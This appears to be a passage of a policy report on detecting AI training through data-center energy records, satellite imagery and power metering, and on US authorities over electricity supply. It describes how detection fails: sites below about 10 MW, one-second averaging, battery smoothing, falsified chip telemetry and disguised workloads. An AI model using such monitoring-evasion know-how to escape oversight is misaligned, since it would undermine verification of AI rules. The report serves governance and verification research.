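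| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant | Crypto mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, big hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units like those of ordinary air conditioning | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operation |

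Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, so smaller sites lack the equipment that makes a 10 MW building easy to recognize. A 0.1 MW facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of US commercial buildings.

Electricity records can help identify data centers that are hard to recognize in pictures. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while data centers use a fairly constant amount, so a plain-looking building with a large, constant load would deserve a closer look. The two methods fail for different reasons, so an inspector who uses both can shorten the list of candidates more than with either one alone. But the inspector needs the utility's cooperation, which another country's utility is unlikely to give.

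Many customers other than AI data centers have large, constant loads. The U.S. Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW, and some reach 500 MW. Epoch AI lists fewer AI sites than that worldwide, so a search for large constant loads in US utility records would turn up many cryptocurrency mines.

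The number of possible matches rises quickly as data center size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. Pilz and Heim thought this was probably too low because it left out many Chinese facilities and companies' private data centers. They also estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. The number above 1 MW must be somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000, which is too wide a range to plan inspections around. In the United States alone, millions of mid-size commercial customers that aren't data centers could have a load like that of a 0.1 MW data center.

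The 10 MW floor is uncertain because it rests on one open study, the image classifier test described earlier. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites than open researchers can.

As chips become more efficient, though, more computing fits under the floor, because the floor is a number of megawatts. If chips keep improving at the recent pace, a 10 MW site built two years from now would hold nearly 20,000 H100e.

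These figures also apply only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think it would be difficult to hide one at the top of that range. They describe the question as under-investigated. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a country has no undeclared site of that size.

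### How the 10 MW floor compares with proposed rules

Rules about AI training usually set a limit on the total number of operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The conversion used earlier shows how much power a developer would need to reach that in 100 days:

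1. An H100e running at 35% of its peak speed does about 6.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
2. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so each H100e does about 6.0 × 10²¹ operations in that time.
3. Dividing 10²⁵ by 6.0 × 10²¹ gives about 1,670 H100e.
4. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt of facility power, that is about 1.7 MW.

In Nvidia's current hardware, 1,670 H100e equals about 670 B200 GPUs, which fit in ten racks. A site with these GPUs would need one-sixth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

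Some proposed rules would set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility. By contrast, two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, though both would also regulate smaller runs.

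| Rule | Limit | H100e needed | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals | 10²⁷ operations | 167,000 | 167 MW |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | 1,670 | 1.7 MW |
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations | 167 | 0.17 MW |
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the draft treaty | 16 H100e | 16 | 0.016 MW |

The first three rows assume a 100-day run, but a developer willing to wait longer could use less power. At 10 MW, a run would reach 10²⁵ operations in 17 days and 10²⁶, roughly the scale of recent leading models, in about 170 days. Reaching 10²⁷ would take more than four and a half years, so a ban at that level would be hard to break from a site below the floor.

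Energy records therefore suit rules about the largest sites. A cluster of 16 H100e draws about as much power as 13 average US homes, and no search of satellite pictures or electricity bills would find it. Scher and colleagues don't expect such a search to work, and they list power monitoring as one of many ways to locate chips, along with supply chain tracking, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers. They chose a low limit partly because models nearly as good as the best ones didn't take much computing to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by their figures. On the assumptions above, a 0.7 MW site could do that many operations in 100 days.

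Mandatory reports can reveal smaller sites than pictures can. A site with 1.7 MW of facility power has about 1.4 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2. That is nearly three times the level at which operators in the EU have to report to the European database. The Commission would know that the site existed and how much energy it used, but not whether it had trained a model.

A developer would also be unlikely to build a 1.7 MW site just for one run. It could rent 670 GPUs from a cloud company, and these might be in a well-known 1 GW campus, where the run would use less than 0.2% of the power. The energy record would then include the site but wouldn't reveal the training run, and finding smaller buildings wouldn't help.

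### Sites that make their own power

Utility records are less complete for data centers that generate power on site. A site that never requests a grid connection doesn't appear in a connection queue, and a utility that doesn't supply the site has no contract or meter reading for it.

Data center developers rarely built their own power plants before 2025. *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 report by Thomas, the head of Cleanview, counted 59 US data centers whose developers planned to do so. The plants totaled about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned US data center capacity, but only about 2 GW was running, three quarters of it for xAI's sites in and around Memphis.

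Operating capacity has grown faster than Thomas expected. He forecast 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year, but by November Cleanview had counted 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, out of more than 115 GW planned, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). The operating figure could fall for a time because SpaceXAI has agreed to remove its temporary turbines from Southaven.

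Developers won't build everything they have planned. Global Energy Monitor (2026), a nonprofit that tracks energy projects, counts gas plants of 50 MW or more at every stage from announcement onward. It found 189 GW planned for on-site use at US data centers by mid-2026, twice Cleanview's figure at about the same time, which shows how uncertain the planned totals are. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) cites Thomas's estimate that developers will finish 20% to 25% of all the gas plants now proposed in the United States, compared with about 30% in the past. If developers finished 20% to 25% of Cleanview's 115 GW, they would build 23 to 29 GW.

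The grid still supplies most US data centers, but in *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast that on-site plants will power well over half of the data center capacity added from 2028. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 GW of dependable supply a year, less than the demand that data centers alone will add. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of this market, and their forecast is more aggressive than Thomas's. Operating capacity has already passed Thomas's forecast for the end of 2026, which makes theirs more plausible, but a few months of growth can't show how far the grid will have fallen behind by 2028.

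A data center with its own power plant still leaves evidence. Cleanview found projects through hundreds of permits, filings and press releases, and checked them against satellite pictures. Novva's plant in West Jordan, Utah, is one of the largest on-site plants in the country, but it got almost no media attention when it started up in 2026, so an observer who relied on news reports would probably have missed it. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) includes a satellite picture of the site from August with four finished blocks of gas engines.

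Some states let developers build with fewer public records. A 2025 Ohio law allows approval of on-site plants within 45 days, with no public notice or hearing and no duty to consult local officials. In Wyoming, some developers avoid an 18-month state review by building in existing industrial parks. These rules speed up building but remove the early documents that outsiders could use to learn what is planned. Satellite images would still show the plant, though only after construction began.

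For many sites, the gap in the grid record will be temporary. Epoch AI finds that data centers that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually, so they need a substation. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) also says that developers intend many on-site plants as a stopgap, but that it may be economical to keep running them after the grid connection arrives. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will run on 813 small gas generators, separate from the grid, for its first five years. At the current pace, the computing power of the largest single site would double about eight times in that period, so a grid record that starts five years late is of little use for tracking the largest sites.

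### Training across several sites

Estimates of a site's size are most informative about training when a company trains each model at one site. The chips in a training run have to share results constantly, and links between distant campuses are much slower than cables inside a building. Companies have already linked campuses for some smaller runs, so Thomas's June 2026 claim that training still requires all the chips to be in one place is slightly too strong.

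There is little evidence on how often developers train a model across several data centers. They rarely say where they trained a model, so even a list of every large data center wouldn't show how many training runs used more than one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the spread of training methods that need less communication between chips to weaken enforcement over time, but they give no figure for how fast these methods are spreading.

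If training one model across several campuses becomes more common, outsiders could still estimate the power of each large campus as well as they do now. They would have more trouble estimating the size of the largest possible training run, because two 500 MW campuses might be used to train one model or two. Even a single site in the database can already be spread over several kilometers, since Epoch AI generally counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center if they are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them.

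## Can electricity readings show whether a site is training a model?

Permits, satellite pictures and grid requests show roughly how much power a data center can draw, but they don't show what its computers use that power for. The EU's yearly energy reports don't show that either.

A meter at the site records the load second by second, and the pattern of changes can help tell training from inference. But only the operator, the utility or someone with their permission can read the meter, while anyone can buy a satellite picture of a foreign data center.

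### Why training has a rhythm

During training, thousands of chips each work on a different piece of the data. They compute at close to full power, then pause to combine their results, and the next step can't start until the slowest chip has finished. The site's power draw drops in each pause. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models this cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second (0.5–1.5 hertz, or Hz), with computing taking 55–80% of each cycle and power falling by about 30% on average during the pause.

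Other sources report deeper drops. Mughees and colleagues report that a site's power can fall from near full to 20–25% within seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 66.7 MW for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, whose chips would draw about 78 MW at full power. It also considers training steps of up to ten seconds, which would lower the frequency of the swings to as low as 0.1 Hz.

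Power use during inference fluctuates irregularly because user demand rises and falls with the time of day and the servers add and drop requests at every step.

The difference grows with the size of the cluster. If 10,000 chips all change their power together, the total swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's power does. If they fluctuate independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the total swings only about 100 times as much (the square root of 10,000).

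*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports small-scale tests of real AI jobs, with the power use of up to 64 H100 chips recorded ten times a second. During fine-tuning (adapting a trained language model to a new task), power use fluctuated as the chips alternated between computing and exchanging data. The fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips work in step.

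Power use swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts in a job that trained an image generator on the same 64 chips. The widest swings came when training paused for tests of the model, so some large changes in a training job's power are not part of the regular cycle.

### Why grid engineers already watch the swings

Generators in different parts of a grid can oscillate against each other at certain natural frequencies, often below 1 Hz. A load that rises and falls at one of these frequencies can make the oscillation grow, much as well-timed pushes make a child's swing go higher. Ko and Zhu simulated this on models of two North American grids and found that larger sites could strengthen the oscillations.

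*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes power swings that Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found in a year of measurements from its grid. Engineers first took the swings for a stability problem, but they came from a data center's workload switching between high and low power at about 0.40 Hz. A utility can therefore detect such a rhythm from outside the building, although the rhythm alone doesn't prove that the workload was training.

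Some utilities now limit swings in power demand. Southern Company, which serves parts of the US Southeast, caps them at 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 500 MW training job whose power fell by 30% in each pause would produce 150 MW swings. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has issued a Level 3 alert on large computing loads.

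Utilities therefore have their own reasons to record the information that a monitor of AI training would want. Their grid sensors typically report 30 or 60 times a second, which is fast enough to capture a one-second cycle. But records of individual data centers are mostly confidential, so researchers have had to use simulations.

### How to find a beat that drifts

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for a whole site could reveal training. They simulated five-minute recordings of two kinds of site. In the first, one large training run accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, and four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The second was the same except that inference replaced the large run.

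The main difficulty is that the beat drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds to hours. A standard test that looks for one sharp frequency detected 98% of the simulated runs when the beat was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by about 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson and colleagues instead used a Viterbi tracker, a method that researchers have also used to follow drifting signals in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

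1. Cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power swings at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical strength in that piece. The results form a grid with time running across and frequency running up, and a training run appears on it as a bright, wandering line.
3. Find the path across the grid with the highest score. A path earns points for each bright square it crosses and loses one point for each step up or down.
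4. Divide the score by 36 and raise an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

The points are the natural logarithm of the brightness, so a frequency ten times as strong as the typical one gets 2.3 points. If a beat that strong moved by one step between each piece and the next, its score would be (36 × 2.3 − 35) ÷ 36, or about 1.3, well above the threshold of about 0.91. In a recording of inference, the bright squares are scattered, and a path loses points whenever it jumps from one to another. One such recording scored 0.73.

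At each piece, the program keeps only the best path to each frequency and extends those to the next piece, so it doesn't have to check each of the grid's roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

The researchers set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate on recordings without a large training run. The tracker detected every undisguised run when the beat's frequency drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them at 1.5 Hz, the widest drift tested. These results were within four percentage points of the best any detector could achieve on the simulated data.

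The meter needs to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the tracker detected only 33% of runs. Averaging over a full second had about the same effect, because it can smooth out the whole cycle. If a run repeatedly draws 100 MW for 0.7 seconds and then 70 MW for 0.3 seconds, every one-second average is 91 MW and the trace is flat.

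A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only ran inference would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% over a whole day. Disguising a training run lowers the chance of detection and requires the operator to do extra computing. Even in the hardest cases they tested, the combined method detected 44% of runs within an hour and at least 87% within a day.

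### Readings closer to the chip

A meter for a whole site records only the combined power use of thousands of chips. Other researchers have measured single chips, where the signal is more detailed and real recordings are easier to get.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of workload. A program trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's internal values. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step.

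*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training using the chips' built-in sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second. The program identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of Nvidia GPU, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads.

Built-in sensors are cheap because every chip already has them. But the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could falsify them, so this method needs chips with tamper-proof reporting. An external probe avoids that problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

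Both programs learned from examples of training. The program in Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead learned only what the operator's declared work looked like on one H200 GPU, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

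This approach depends on a complete declaration. When Kimpson left the chip's idle state out of the reference recordings, the program raised an alarm for nearly all of the time the chip was idle. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, and that work could be a scientific simulation rather than training. The experiment used one small model, while a commercial site may serve dozens of models.

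| Study | Source of the readings | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter for a whole site | 2 or more | Simulated site | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cables | 10 million | Recordings from one H200 | 97% accuracy |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's built-in sensors | 1 | Jobs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy |
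| Kimpson | Probe on one chip's power cables | 200,000 | Recordings from one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes caught |

These percentages measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. The methods also differ in how much equipment a large site would need. One meter or a few could cover the whole one-gigawatt site in the earlier example, but chip-level monitoring would need a probe for each of its roughly 400,000 chips. If each probe raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 45,000 an hour. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but any practical system would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

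### What can mislead a meter

The main weakness of the evidence on whole sites is that it comes from a simulation. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements but couldn't check it against a full site. Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference model themselves and haven't compared it with real traces. If real inference has more regular rhythms than they assumed, the tracker would raise more false alarms. But they also assumed the 30% drop in power, and a deeper drop would make training easier to detect.

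Tests on a single chip can't settle the question. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, the regular rise and fall in power during training was only a few watts out of about 370, because a single chip doesn't pause to wait for others. A proper test would need an external meter on a large cluster during a real training run. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but don't yet have the hardware.

Other periodic loads can also set off the tracker:

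- **Batch inference:** A company may run a model over millions of documents at once. The chips then work through the documents in regular rounds, much as they do in training.
- **Power control:** The A100's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Different chips' controllers probably don't keep time with each other, so this should matter less on a large cluster.
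- **Permitted training:** If a site may fine-tune models or train small ones, the tracker would flag that work too.

A verifier could keep a list of the known rhythms at each site, but would need access to the equipment to make one.

The simulated run accounted for most of its site's power demand, so the study doesn't show that a site meter could pick out a much smaller run, such as the earlier example of 670 rented GPUs in a 1 GW campus.

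Batteries and smoothing equipment may weaken the regular power swings of training even when nobody is trying to hide them. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for server racks that spreads a sudden drop over 30 seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the swings on a large cluster. Operators install such systems to protect their equipment and the grid, and caps like Southern Company's give them another reason. As grid rules make the load steadier, a meter at the grid connection will become less useful for detecting training.

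A second meter could restore the signal if it were placed between the batteries and the chips, where the load still swings, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training. For either option, the verifier would need access further inside the site. A meter at the grid connection would also miss any electricity the site generates with its own turbines.

### Metering as a form of verification

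*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists power meters and similar sensors as one of six ways to check compliance with rules on AI. The others are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors could add sensors to existing data centers without replacing the chips, but they would need tamper-proof enclosures for the servers and a reliable way to predict how much power a declared job should use.

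In this scheme, inspectors use the meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing at a site. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors re-run samples of them on a separate cluster that both sides trust. They then compare the site's power use with what the declared jobs should need. A large excess could come from undeclared work.

This comparison is imprecise because the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings. The same reading could come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that use little. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power reading would fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which can exceed 100% because chips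 work faster in some number formats than in others. It fell to 5.9% with the most extra access they considered, which included being able to re-run the declared work.

Even 5.9% is a lot of computing at a large site. At peak speed, a site with 1.0 million H100e could do about 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, and 5.9% of that is about 10²⁷, roughly ten times what a recent leading model took to train. The A100 result may not carry over exactly to newer chips, but it suggests that a power meter is better at detecting the rhythm of a large training run than at measuring how much computing a site has done.

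An alarm from any of these methods would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a violation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which inspectors follow up because it may have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could ask the operator for job records or re-run the work from the period in question, but the operator would have to cooperate.

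## Who can refuse, delay or set conditions on a power supply?

An inspector who wants to put a power meter inside a data center needs the operator's cooperation. A government could try to make that cooperation a condition of the electricity supply. In the United States, though, several authorities share control of that supply, and the law limits the reasons each can give for refusing it.

| Authority | What it can do | Usual grounds | Main limit |
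|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Delay a connection, charge for new equipment | Full lines, unmet terms | Has a duty to serve paying customers |
| State utility commission | Approve prices, contract terms and new power plants | Cost, reliability | Has no say over interstate transmission |
| Grid operator | Study new demand, plan new lines | Reliability | Power to refuse is unsettled in PJM |
| FERC | Approve or reject grid operators' rules | Fair transmission rates, reliability | Can't set retail terms or choose sites |
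| Air regulator | Refuse or limit permits for turbines and generators | Pollution | Has no role if a site burns no fuel |
| City or county | Refuse zoning or building permits | Land use, noise, water | Power ends at its borders |

### Utilities and state commissions

Most American utilities have a monopoly in their territory. In return they have a duty to serve, which means supplying any customer there who pays the approved prices and accepts the approved terms. A utility can make a data center wait until the lines can carry its load and charge it for the new equipment. It can't refuse service because it dislikes what the data center does.

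A state's utility commission can allow stricter terms for large customers that create different costs or risks. In March 2023 AEP Ohio, the utility in the Columbus area, stopped signing new agreements with data centers there because its transmission lines were running out of capacity. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved terms that require new data centers above 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Data centers' requests for power then fell from about 30 GW to about 13 GW.

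The Ohio case shows that a utility and a commission can hold up data centers for more than two years and then set terms that drive many of them away. But both measures had ordinary reasons, since the lines were nearly full and other customers might have had to pay for equipment that nobody used.

### Air regulators and local governments

An air regulator matters most when a data center burns fuel on site, as xAI did with its turbines in Memphis and Southaven. The regulator can limit the number of machines and the hours they run, and a missing permit can hold up construction. But the regulator generally has to grant a permit to a plant that meets the pollution standards.

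Cities and counties decide what developers can build on a piece of land. They are often the first authority to vote on a project in public, but a developer can sometimes proceed despite a refusal. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer stayed on county land and redesigned the cooling to use much less water. In December the state commission approved the project's electricity contract.

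### Can a grid operator refuse?

In November 2025, PJM's independent market monitor, a company that watches the grid operator's markets for problems, asked FERC to rule that PJM can deny service to large loads it can't serve reliably. The monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and lines for them.

RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026) reports that FERC rejected the complaint on March 23, 2026, because the monitor hadn't shown that PJM would break any rule without the authority to reject large loads. Reliability standards require PJM to calculate how much generating capacity it needs and identify shortfalls, but not to fix them. FERC also called the complaint procedurally inadequate and said the issues it raised were very important. The decision therefore doesn't establish that PJM lacks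 the power to refuse large loads.

The complaint drew conflicting responses. Consumer advocates from five states argued that PJM "can and must say 'no'" until it has enough power, and that its review of utilities' requests is otherwise little more than a rubber stamp. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, agreed that PJM had no good way to manage the growth in demand but opposed rationing connections. Two environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, were also worried about data center growth but objected that the monitor's request would intrude on the states' authority. New Jersey's utility regulator replied that states can't handle the problem alone, because a data center in one state can affect costs and reliability in others.

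### FERC's orders of June 2026

In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary asked FERC to consider standard procedures for connecting large loads to the transmission system. According to the law firm White & Case, the Energy Department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over these connections. That would have been a large shift of authority from the states to the federal government.

FERC took a narrower path on June 18, 2026, when it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, which are PJM and the operators for the Midwest, the central plains, California, New England and New York. Each had 60 days to defend its rules on large loads or propose changes, and 30 days to explain how it would secure enough generation. The orders didn't themselves change any rules, as the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large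 Load Interconnection*. But *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that one commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the orders as less than the Trump administration wanted, but says they put the operators on a "short leash".

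The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), explains what worried the commission. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and 30 GW of that growth to come from data centers. FERC made a preliminary finding that PJM's rules appeared unjust or discriminatory because they lacked:

- a definition of a large load, for which FERC suggested a new site of at least 50 MW that connects at more than 69 kilovolts,
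- a clear process for studying requests, with a non-refundable fee and commitments that grow as the project advances,
- a duty to disclose similar requests for the same customer elsewhere, and
- special service for customers willing to limit their use when the grid is full.

These rules would reach data centers indirectly. A utility usually buys transmission service on a data center's behalf, so FERC regulates the utility's access to the lines, and the utility deals with the data center. FERC claimed exclusive authority over the process for studying that access, but said the states keep authority over the terms of retail sales to large loads, who may sell to them, and where they are built. It told PJM to give developers with existing deals time to adjust, so the new rules would mostly affect future projects.

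Linklaters, another law firm, notes that the orders impose nothing on utilities outside the six regions, and so leave out most of the Southeast. They also don't cover ERCOT, because the Texas grid is largely separate from the rest of the country and federal law treats wholesale sales within it as outside interstate commerce.

FERC can also act through reliability standards, which govern how equipment connected to the grid must behave. In July it set deadlines for standards on data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*). Such a standard could require a site to ride through a voltage dip, but its purpose would be to protect the grid.

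### Why FERC rejected PJM's plan

PJM had meanwhile written its own plan, under which new large loads could either bring their own new generation or accept that PJM would cut their power first in a shortage. FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, 2026, because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

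The first reason comes from the Federal Power Act of 1935, which divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. The law leaves retail sales, which are sales to final users, "to the states alone", the commissioners wrote, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). A data center that buys electricity from its local utility is a retail customer, however large it is.

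FERC has no general objection to service that the grid can interrupt. Its December 2025 order on data centers beside power plants told PJM to offer such service. Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* that a site could connect sooner by accepting interruptions until the necessary grid upgrades were finished. The December order seems to differ from PJM's plan in that customers could choose the service, while the plan would have applied to every new large load that didn't bring its own power.

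PJM's condition was meant to prevent blackouts, which is PJM's core job, but it still failed, partly because it reached too far into retail service. A condition meant to regulate AI, such as one on how a data center trains its models, would have much less connection to PJM's job.

By mid-November the grid operators had filed their answers to the June orders. PJM proposed to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer costs. If FERC approves PJM's proposal, a data center's minimum wait will become more predictable, but PJM won't ask what the computers are for as part of the review.

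Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Energy Department, in an October filing about PJM, called for closer tracking of whether projects open on time, shrink or are canceled. The department argued that this would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible. Outsiders could learn a lot from such a record if PJM published it.

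### What Texas can demand

Texas is the closest test of how far a government can go. The state's utility commission oversees ERCOT, and the division between federal and state authority that defeated PJM's plan mostly doesn't apply there. Texas also has a recent law for large loads.

That law, Senate Bill 6, took effect in June 2025 and covers new sites of 75 MW or more. It requires much the same proof of land and disclosures as ERCOT's rules, plus a fee of at least $100,000 for the initial grid study. Sites that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT orders emergency cuts. Developers also need the commission's approval to put a new large load beside an existing power plant, and the commission can refuse or set conditions.

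Texas can therefore impose a kind of emergency cutoff that FERC wouldn't let PJM impose. The legislature's conditions are about electricity, though, and apply equally to a steel mill that uses 75 MW.

On August 3, 2026, after a public backlash against data centers, Governor Greg Abbott told the commission and ERCOT to audit the projects waiting for a connection. Patel (2026) reports in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could be denied access to the grid if they withheld facts about their ownership, finances, water use or effect on the community.

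The order also barred ERCOT from approving any data center for connection until it finished the audit, Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. Officials said in mid-August that they would check the 250 to 300 projects under consideration for Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study. Their combined demand was about 200 GW, more than twice the record peak on the Texas grid. By December the survey covered 433 projects.

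The audit changed existing practice less than the governor's language suggested. ERCOT had already planned spot checks as part of Batch Zero, and its general counsel, Chad Seely, told the commission that the order moved them ahead of the grid study and added some requirements. The pause may also have hurt developers less than losing a year of construction would have, because the study results weren't due until April 2027 anyway.

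Still, within a week a growing group of operators had committed to the governor's standards, including Skybox, a Dallas data center company, and Mara, a bitcoin miner that also develops data centers, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). Public commitments are easy to make, but these suggest that the companies took the threat of refusal seriously.

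### The dispute over disclosure

Developers had to answer the regulators' questions, but ERCOT needed their permission to publish the answers. Foxhall (2026) reports in *ERCOT wants data centers to publicly disclose project details* that ERCOT wanted to release figures on water use, electricity demand and noise. As of December 3, the developers of only six of the 433 projects had agreed.

Some developers told ERCOT that publishing exact locations would create security risks. ERCOT responded by offering to publish only each project's county (Skinner, 2026, *Texas makes it harder to track where new data centers are being*). It also moved the deadline for permission from December 4 to December 15. The information will probably appear in January 2027.

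Six out of 433 is 1.4%, though some developers may have been waiting for the deadline. Developers could lose their connection for refusing to inform the regulator, but apparently faced no penalty for refusing to inform the public. This suggests that they informed the regulator mainly to protect their connection. As a result, the state may soon know far more about planned data centers than outside analysts do, and a county name would add little to what those analysts can learn from satellite pictures.

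ERCOT had aimed to finish the audit by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). Skinner's account of December 6 gives no findings and mentions no project that has lost its connection. The most important legal question, whether ERCOT can refuse a developer only because it withholds its water figures, therefore remains open. Abbott said that projects failing to meet the requirements of the commission, ERCOT and state law "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", but a developer that met every electrical and financial requirement could argue that no law lets ERCOT refuse it on that ground.

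### Moratoria

A moratorium temporarily stops approvals altogether. Local governments usually impose one through their zoning powers, and a state can also stop permits or grid connections.

| Place | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Coweta County, Georgia | 180-day pause on new data centers | Adopted in May 2025 |
| St. Charles, Missouri | One-year ban on new applications | Adopted in August 2025 |
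| New York State | Three-year pause on permits for large data centers | Proposed in February 2026 |
| United States | Halt to building AI data centers until Congress passes safeguards | Proposed in March 2026 |
| Maine | Pause on data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027 | Legislature passed it in April 2026, governor vetoed it |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals during the audit | Began in August 2026 |

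Local moratoria typically last six months to a year and often end with new zoning rules, so any list of those in force quickly goes out of date. Local governments adopt them mostly in response to complaints about noise, water, farmland and electricity bills. The Texas pause affected far more planned computing than any county moratorium could, although its official purpose was to check projects rather than stop them.

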